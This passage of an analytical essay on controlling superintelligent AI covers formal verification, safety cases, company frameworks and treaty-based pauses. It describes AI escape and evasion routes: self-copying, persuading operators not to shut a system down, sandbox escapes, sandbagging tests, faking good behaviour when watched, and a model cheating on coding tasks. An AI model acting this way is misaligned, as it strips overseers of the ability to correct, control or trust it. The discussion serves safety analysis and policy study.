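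Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this reply, arguing that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since seL4 is written in C, an ordinary general-purpose language. It also doesn't matter much that a superintelligence could run any program. We can prove that a computer with no connection to a printer will never print anything, without predicting what its users will run on it. The point about the state of the world is much better, but it comes from the difficulty of modelling the world, not from the halting problem.

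Yampolskiy noticed the same limit in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), his broader case that people cannot control advanced AI, where he says the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs". He also relies on the judgement of researchers who think people could not keep a powerful AI boxed in. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, thought a simulated world that leaks no information would be impossible or at least pointless. Such judgements are a reason to doubt containment, but they don't prove it impossible. Chalmers was also describing a world that leaks nothing, whereas a gatekeeper is meant to let some answers out after checking them.

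Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorems and conclude that engineers should build alignment into the architecture. They propose making an AI from operations already proven to be aligned and requiring it always to stop after a finite number of steps. Somebody could then, in principle, check it by running it to the end, but that may take far too long. Pérez-Acle shows that with a time limit, a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs.

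Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a general AI would also rewrite itself. People might verify that it is safe at one moment, but no algorithm can tell in every case whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a narrow AI, one that has stopped developing, can remain certified as safe.

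But designers could let an AI make only those changes that come with a proof of safety. The AI would miss some safe improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. The theorem therefore shows that guaranteeing safety means giving up some improvements, which could be a serious disadvantage if a rival company doesn't accept the same limit. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a supervising AI would not solve the problem, because it would need supervising too. That is a fair objection to a supervisor that has to work out for itself whether a change is safe, but not to a short program that only checks proofs it is given.

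### What exactly would the proof say?

To prove that a superintelligence will stay under control, someone must first write down what "under control" means. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this is hard even for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm. But a proxy often stops being a reliable measure once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

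Suppose an AI schedules the furnace at a factory that has to burn 1,200 kg of waste a day. The furnace costs £100 an hour to run, and a guardrail limits the factory to burning 50 kg an hour *on average over the day*. The neighbours fall ill if the factory burns more than 200 kg in any one hour.

| Plan | Most waste burned in any hour | Average over the day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn evenly for 24 hours | 50 kg | 50 kg an hour | £2,400 |
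| Burn everything in one hour | 1,200 kg | 50 kg an hour | £100 |

Both plans satisfy the guardrail, so the AI picks the cheaper one, which makes the neighbours ill. This could happen even with a perfect world model and a correct proof that the AI obeyed the guardrail.

The engineers can fix this by adding a limit of 200 kg in any hour, because they know what level of smoke is dangerous. A guardrail for control might require a particular computer to stop within one second when an operator presses the off switch. Engineers could plausibly prove that it will. A superintelligence could obey this guardrail and still escape control by first copying itself to other computers, or by persuading the operators never to press the switch. The engineers could forbid copying, but they would then have to say whether a different program with the same goals counts as a copy. They would also have to think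 of every such loophole before the AI did.

LeCun compared guardrails to laws to show that they are not so hard to write, but the comparison undermines his argument. Laws are full of loopholes, and they work tolerably well because judges consider a law's purpose, legislators amend it when somebody finds a gap, and most people don't look for gaps in the law against murder.

None of this help is available to a guardrail while the machine is running. Designers could use a neural network to identify harm, but the proof would then show only that the AI avoids whatever the network labels as harmful.

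AI could also help write the specification, though the results so far are mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI translates plain-language rules into formal ones, the result is usually well formed but often means something different from the original. A proof based on a mistranslated rule gives false assurance.

### Is the model true?

A proof is also only as good as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

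(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 99 percent for 100 steps but only about 37 percent for 10,000 steps. The paper suggests running the AI for short periods and verifying it again before each one. That makes each proof easier, but 100 periods of 100 steps are as risky as 10,000 steps in a row unless people use the breaks to find and correct errors in the model.

Critics think the modelling problem is fatal to the most ambitious versions. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked the lander's software for internal faults but had no proof that the rover would land successfully. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate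 only from about 50 to 40 percent.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a proof based on a world model leaves the problem unsolved, having "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that AI learns from data.

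Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise and still support a sound guarantee, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of an entire human body, when the best simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann would check only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and ban it if so. This would also ban some useful gene therapies. Ammann's reply is a good one where scientists know how harm can happen, but a superintelligence might find a way they don't know.

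Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated takeover, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while the defenders' model has to be right about every plan that might work. The AI's own model may also be of little use to people who cannot read it.

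### Proofs are getting cheaper

Verification used to take years of expert labour, which is one reason engineers have verified so little software. AI is changing this quickly. Ammann noted in her reply to critics that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a test of automated theorem proving, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Much larger proofs followed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

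This directly helps a gatekeeper. A program might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and open a safe if it finds one. Before November 2026, a careful gatekeeper would have had to refuse such a program. Now the program can come with a proof that it will never open the safe, and the gatekeeper can let it through.

But mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and they can state it in a few lines. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a superintelligence to stay under control. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, and people have to check those carefully. AI can help by looking for counterexamples, such as the furnace plan that burns everything in an hour. People still have to decide whether a counterexample matters, and they need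 some reason to believe the AI has shown them the worst ones.

### If nobody can supply a proof

One response is not to build a superintelligence. Another is to accept a weaker standard, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of disaster. Tegmark allows for both in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He says artificial general intelligence should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, as medicines are.

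The lack of a proof does not by itself justify a ban, because people build bridges, airliners and reactors without one. Dalrymple and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. People were right to want the theory, but it was acceptable to build bridges without it because a collapse killed only the people on or near the bridge.

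Anyone who proposes a standard weaker than proof for superintelligence has to say what evidence would meet it. Testing alone cannot establish that the risk is very low, and there is no operating record for a superintelligence. If the proposed evidence is no better than testing, the possibility of a failure that kills everyone is a strong reason not to build it. But if someone can soundly show that the risk is low enough, requiring a complete proof would hold AI to a stricter standard than any other technology.

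Companies could already meet a stricter demand for some components. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with remote off switches, secure logins and chips that work only in approved places. The sandboxes that LeCun blamed for the escapes of 2026 are also good candidates, because they are ordinary software and what they must prevent is fairly clear. A proof that a sandbox has no software flaws would block the escape route that AI agents have already used, though it would not stop an AI from persuading its operators to let it out.

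## What have the companies building advanced AI shown so far?

The companies that hope to build superintelligence have published a good deal about safety, mostly a mixture of designs, research programmes and promises. Outsiders can check a design now. A research programme describes what people hope to find out, and the value of a promise depends on what the company later does. Someone who asks for the equivalent of an aircraft's drawings wants a design, though research programmes and promises can still be useful.

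### Four years to solve alignment

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that they were building the technology because they expected it to lead to a much better world and thought that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult. They also called making a superintelligence safe an open research question.

Six weeks later, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. The team would get a fifth of the computing power that the company had secured by the time of the announcement. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet have a way to steer or control such a system.

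The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and have many copies of it do most of the remaining work. But people would have to trust the automated researcher before they could rely on its findings about whether to trust AI. Leike answered that judging research is usually easier than doing it, so people could check the results. That is often true, but a subtle mistake in an alignment method might be as hard to spot as it was to avoid.

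The team's best-known experiment, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in December 2023, was about supervision. People in charge of a superintelligence would be like a weak teacher with a much stronger student. The researchers imitated this by having a small model label some examples, mistakes included, and training a much bigger model on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models survived:

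share of the gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the bigger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. With a teacher at roughly the level of GPT-2, the researchers' best method got GPT-4 to perform on language tasks somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. So the student did learn to do better than its teacher, but it lost much of what it was capable of. It did worse on the task closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The experiment also left out the case that worries MIRI most, a student with goals of its own and a reason to hide them.

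OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike, whose parting comments prompted LeCun's remark about the house cat, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. The team's four-year deadline falls in July 2027, and OpenAI has not announced a solution. Since the team barely had a chance to try, this is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, but better evidence about how far to rely on a company's promise of resources.

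### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's main answer is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. It deals with systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks, a level well short of superintelligence.

The first line of defence is to train the model to have the right goals, even on work that people can't judge unaided. One proposed method is debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge and each tries to expose flaws in the other's answer. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw when one copy points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone. For the second line of defence, the company assumes that the training has failed, so it limits what the model can reach, has another system watch what it does, and passes anything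 suspicious to people.

Engineers could draw up plans for much of the second line and pay experts to attack it, so it comes close to a design. Debate is still a research programme. Nobody knows whether the honest side would keep winning on subjects far beyond the judge's understanding, where a persuasive liar might do very well.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will improve without big jumps relative to the computing power and effort put into it, which would let them test their methods on each generation of AI before the next arrives. Boaz Barak's optimism depends on much the same assumption, and Yudkowsky's objection about the first critical try applies to both. Of the four kinds of risk they name, Shah and colleagues concentrate on deliberate misuse and misaligned AI. They largely leave aside honest mistakes and the harm that many institutions do together when none is clearly at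 fault. A good part of Tegmark's third route to extinction, in which companies and governments gradually give away their authority, would therefore remain even if their whole approach worked.

### Anthropic and the pace of progress

In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The third version weakened that pledge. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised the framework for its comparative detail and its commitments to outside audits, but asked Anthropic to restore the pledge and to replace verbal thresholds with numerical ones.

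The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies made pausing depend on what competitors did. These companies can reasonably argue that if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

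In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer, and that "we must slow the pace" of improvement so that prevention could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Suppose AI would become dangerous in two years and adequate safeguards would take three. Halving the speed of progress would give people four years, one more than they need. But this works only if safety research doesn't slow down too, and some of that research requires studying the newest models. It also requires somebody to have a fair idea of how to build the safeguards, because otherwise there is no reason to think that three years, or even much longer, would be enough.

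The political scientist Dave Karpf accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he objected to who would set the pace. Anthropic was leading the AI race at the time and preparing to go public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A company in the lead has something to gain from rules that slow everybody down. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether AI is moving too fast.

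The bluntest statement from inside a company came that same month, in the public argument around Jacob Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. As head of alignment research there, he was well placed to know. If we spread a 10 percent risk evenly over ten years, the risk each year is

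1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1 in 95. That is roughly a hundred times the frequency of core damage that American regulators aim for in a reactor, and core damage often kills nobody. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, with no fault tree behind it. Even so, an engineer who thought a tenth as badly of a new reactor would not get to switch it on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November, Amodei (2026) objects to thinking about AI in this way. He wrote that it was wrong to imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people can change the odds. They can, but a forecast can allow for the choices people are likely to make. Insurers estimate the probability that a young driver will crash, even though the driver could always slow down.

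In the same essay he listed what determines whether people lose control of a model: how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The first two are research programmes, and Anthropic is further along with them than most. A commitment to hold a model back is only a promise unless the law requires it, and Amodei now proposes principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps. None of this contradicts Hubinger, because a company can be very serious about safety, have good safeguards for the models it sells today, and still not know how to align a superintelligence.

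### OpenAI after the escapes

OpenAI's latest documents are more concrete, largely because its own systems had escaped containment. In September 2026 it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent got out of a training sandbox. Later that month it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it accepted that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, since each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

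OpenAI published the fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. It covers three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) highlighted the measures for the first stage. Models are trained without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. When someone orders a research job to halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

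These measures are modest, but they are designs, and an outsider with access could test each of them. The 35 seconds, for example, are counted from the order, so they exclude the time it takes someone to notice a problem. That delay may not matter much if a model is clumsily looking for a way out. Controlling a model that could do serious damage in half a minute, or persuade the staff not to give the order, would take something better.

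OpenAI also let four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, start assessments on its premises in November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The arrangements cover how to settle disputes, what conflicts of interest assessors must disclose and when they may publish. This partly addresses the complaint about the Nimrod, that hardly anyone had an interest in challenging its safety case.

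OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, sets thresholds and a procedure for handling dangerous capabilities, but the people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient also run the business. Under the framework, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation.

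### How a safety case for AI would work

Joshua Clymer and three colleagues worked out the method in *Safety Cases* (2024). Developers first define the whole system, including the people and computers around the model, and say which outcomes would be unacceptable. They then break the system into parts and ask how the parts could cause such an outcome, first separately and then together. The paper sorts the arguments developers can make into four kinds.

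In a hypothetical case, a company wants to use a coding agent on its internal network. The unacceptable outcome is that the agent copies itself to a computer outside the company, where nobody could switch it off.

| Kind of argument | Claim about the coding agent | Possible evidence | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not copy itself out, even with no safeguards | It fails at easier versions of the task, even after training to succeed | It fails on purpose |
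| Control | It might be able to, but the safeguards would stop it | Testers playing a hostile agent cannot get past them | The agent is better at this than the testers |
| Trustworthiness | It could do it, but it will not try | It behaves well when it seems to be unobserved | It knows that it is being observed |
| Deference | AI advisers more reliable than people judge it safe | The advisers have an excellent record | The advisers share the agent's faults |

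Developers can argue that a weak agent is safe by showing that it can't carry out a dangerous task, such as copying its own weights out of the company. They test it on each stage of the task, such as finding the file that contains the weights and getting that file past a firewall. If the agent fails at the first stage every time, even with expert help and training aimed at that task, the company has a fairly good argument and needs little else.

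Once the agent can do these things, the company has to turn to control. Suppose a monitor reads everything the agent does, and the company wants 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 escape attempts. By the same calculation as for flight hours, the monitor would have to catch about 300 test attacks in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A company could easily run that many tests, but making the attacks good enough is hard. The figure applies only to attempts like those the testers made, and an agent cleverer than the testers may try something else.

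OpenAI's offline training and quick halt belong in a control argument. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report relied more on the trustworthiness of the deployed models, which its reviewers judged very unlikely to have dangerous goals of their own, and on the limits of what those models could have done unnoticed.

As AI becomes more capable, these arguments stop working roughly in the order the table lists them. A superintelligence would by definition have the abilities that the inability argument says it lacks, and it might well defeat safeguards that people had designed. Today's evidence for trustworthiness comes mostly from watching behaviour, which a model can fake if it recognises the test, and interpretability researchers cannot yet read a model's goals reliably enough to settle whether it is trustworthy. Deference would mean relying on what one AI says about another. So the kinds of argument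 companies know how to make are the ones that will not work for a superintelligence.

The method still has some use in the meantime, because an outsider who reads a written safety case can at least see which of the four it depends on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a policy paper, recommended that governments help build up a body of outside reviewers and encourage companies to produce and share safety cases.

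Safety engineers are less impressed by how AI researchers have adopted the idea. Feakins and colleagues want to rethink its foundations, drawing on the long experience of other industries. They insist that a safety case should begin when development does, whereas the four arguments above are all about a model that already exists. An aircraft maker can point to a design decision, such as running two hydraulic lines through different parts of the wing, and say which accident it prevents. The equivalent for the coding agent would be an explanation of why its training method and data should produce an agent that won't try to escape, which nobody can give yet. OpenAI's requirement for documentation before a training run can continue is a step in that direction, because the company can change course partway through, but it still relies on finding faults rather than designing them out.

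### A report card from critics

The fullest outside comparison is the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using published material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest overall, ahead of Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. No company got better than a C- on existential safety, the industry's weakest area, and most got a D or lower.

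The reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts, including Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions on loss of control, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They objected that "detection is not prevention", and a control argument that depends on a monitor has the same weakness. They wanted OpenAI to take away its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes. They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They called the Chinese companies' policy of waiting for government guidance "complete passivity".

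The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and some of the reviewers are advocates too. David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of credible plans "scandalous", initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk and is one of Clymer's co-authors. Stuart Russell has warned about the danger for years. A panel chosen by LeCun would have given different grades. But it would have had trouble disputing some findings, because anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and Mistral and the three Chinese companies had not.

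The grades contain less information than the comments. Each grade is an average of individual marks that the institute keeps confidential, so the same grade can reflect very different views about whether a company has a plan. On a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0, a C- is worth about 1.7. Seven reviewers would produce that average if they all thought a company mediocre, or if four gave it a B and three failed it.

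The reviewers also saw nothing dated after 3 June 2026, so they did not grade OpenAI's offline training, its embedded assessors or either of Amodei's essays on pacing. Those might have raised a grade or two but would not have changed the main finding, because Hubinger's admission also came in September.

### Limits tied to safeguards

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that, while there is no design for controlling superintelligence, there should be limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman, who in 2023 had thought it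 too risky to try to stop the development of superintelligence, now wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If the tokens that actually came next had been given probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

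loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers. But perplexity is hard to compare between companies, because it depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 600. One divides the page into 300 tokens and the other into 250. The first has a loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4, while the second has a loss of 2.4 per token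 and a perplexity of about 11. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of their training data.

A harder problem is that pretraining accounts for only part of what a model can do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over that time, reinforcement learning produced models that reason through long problems and write software on their own. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so it is hard to say where to set a safe limit.

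Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published his company's figures, which labs rarely do, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That push could make things worse, because a model rewarded for high scores may learn to cheat, as an earlier Claude model did on coding tasks. Kaplan agreed with the purpose of the proposal, and wrote that because alignment is so uncertain, people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

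Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. AISI had already found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, so if OpenAI means this, companies may reach the first limit soon. A company that reached it would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and a safety case is the only method anyone has proposed for showing that.

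## Is "do not build it yet" an adequate answer?

Altman and Brockman would let companies continue as long as their safeguards keep up. Many advocates think no adequate safeguards for a superintelligence exist. When sceptics ask for a control design, these advocates answer that nobody has one, and that this is why nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

Advocates are entitled to answer "do not build it yet" when a sceptic asks how to control a superintelligence, even though that answers the different question of whether to build one. A geologist who warns that the ground is too soft for a dam has to show that the ground is soft, but does not have to design a dam that would stand on it.

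If the geologist calls for a national ban on dams, people can fairly ask which dams it covers, who will inspect the rivers and where the water will come from. Similarly, someone can warn about superintelligence without offering a design for controlling it, but anyone who proposes a halt should explain how the halt would work. It needs its own design because it has to work in every country, for years, while some people try to get round it.

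### Three plans for delay

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as many operations to train. People could still use existing models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

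To check compliance, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to the buildings that house them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and deny chips to countries that stayed out. It would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with whatever other means its members had.

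*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, countries try to prevent superintelligence for 20 years by banning it, along with AI systems that can break out of their environment or improve other AI systems at machine speed. In the second, new international institutions keep the bans from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and build AI that is safe by design. The group says each phase should work if people carry it out correctly, and admits that nobody has a full solution.

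The most detailed plan came in July 2026 from the group behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a year-by-year story. The group thinks that most AI policies fall apart when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, so it tried this with its own. In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the result "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains most of the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

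1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find nearly all the existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit.
3. Companies make their AI research public.
4. The governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment.
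6. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the systems are aligned, they give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

For a sceptic who wants a workable policy, all three plans are a much better answer than a slogan. None of them contains, or is presented as containing, a design for controlling a superintelligence; they are plans for gaining the time to find one.

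### Can inspectors tell what the chips are doing?

Chips are much easier to control than software, because only a few companies can design the best ones and only a few factories can make them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about Plan A, report that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

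Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the owner is running an existing model, which the MIRI treaty allows, or training a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) distinguished the two by measuring the electric current a chip draws. He trained a monitor on permitted work, then disguised forbidden training in five ways. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which he interleaved training with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

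The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a data centre of 100,000 triggered false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They could reduce that number by looking for many chips behaving suspiciously at the same time, since a big training run uses thousands at once. A worse problem is that the monitor learns from a recording of supposedly permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording themselves.

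Cryptography might help too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. But the company could still be running a different model on other chips, so somebody would also have to count its chips.

The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could switch back on. A pause would therefore be more expensive now than the plans suggest, though that doesn't make one impossible.

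### Hidden chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and assumes that China might hide the rest. It calculates that a secret project would then need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post about the plan's unanswered questions, gives a figure that we can use to check this. His team's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research run six times slower. Suppose that an open project would get through that loop in one year, and that a secret one has 1.5 percent of its computing power. That is 67 times less, or 1.82 tenfold cuts, so the secret project would take

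6^1.82 ≈ 26 years.

Larsen's 80 percent range for the slowdown runs from 3.5 to 8, which gives 10 to 44 years. So the claim of more than a decade looks reasonable on the team's own assumptions. But the calculation also assumes the secret project gets no outside help. If its spies steal the weights of a leading model, it skips most of the wait. It could also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Larsen lists both problems as needing more research, and says the team had different intuitions about secret projects and still has "substantial uncertainty".

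A pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. In the model, cooperation lasts until about month 25 if both sides do verified safety research, and until about month 32 if the cost of monitoring is also halved. Plan A, however, needs 11 years, and MIRI's treaty might need decades. The model is too simple to predict when a real agreement would collapse, but it suggests that the two governments should limit the number of chips as well as monitor them.

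Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, has a similar worry about Plan A. He calls the growing stock of computers "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly turn them to AI research if the deal broke down. Larsen takes the criticism seriously and suggests a version of the plan that relies more on limiting computing power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty, which also leaves existing chips in place, might allow a country to break out quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories would delay this by a decade or more, but they judged that it would cost too much and win too little support.

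### Better algorithms

Even a perfect count of chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. The table applies this estimate to the 16 H100s that anyone could keep without inspection, assuming each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

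| Years of progress | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | About 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | About 18 days |

After four years, someone could train a model as capable as the treaty's forbidden ones in under three weeks without breaking the limit on chips. A single discovery could make this possible sooner. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing. This is why the treaty bans research. The paper proposing the treaty calls such a ban controversial and "normally a bad idea".

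Enforcing that ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, from reviewing code to paying whistleblowers. Scher reports that researchers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models, an amount of computing he calls "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone breaking the ban would eventually want a big data centre, where inspectors could look for undeclared training methods.

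Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that whistleblowers and spies are the best way to find them. But those methods depend on secret projects having to recruit people. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any staff. Scher remains "uncertain about how easy it will be" for countries to verify such a ban.

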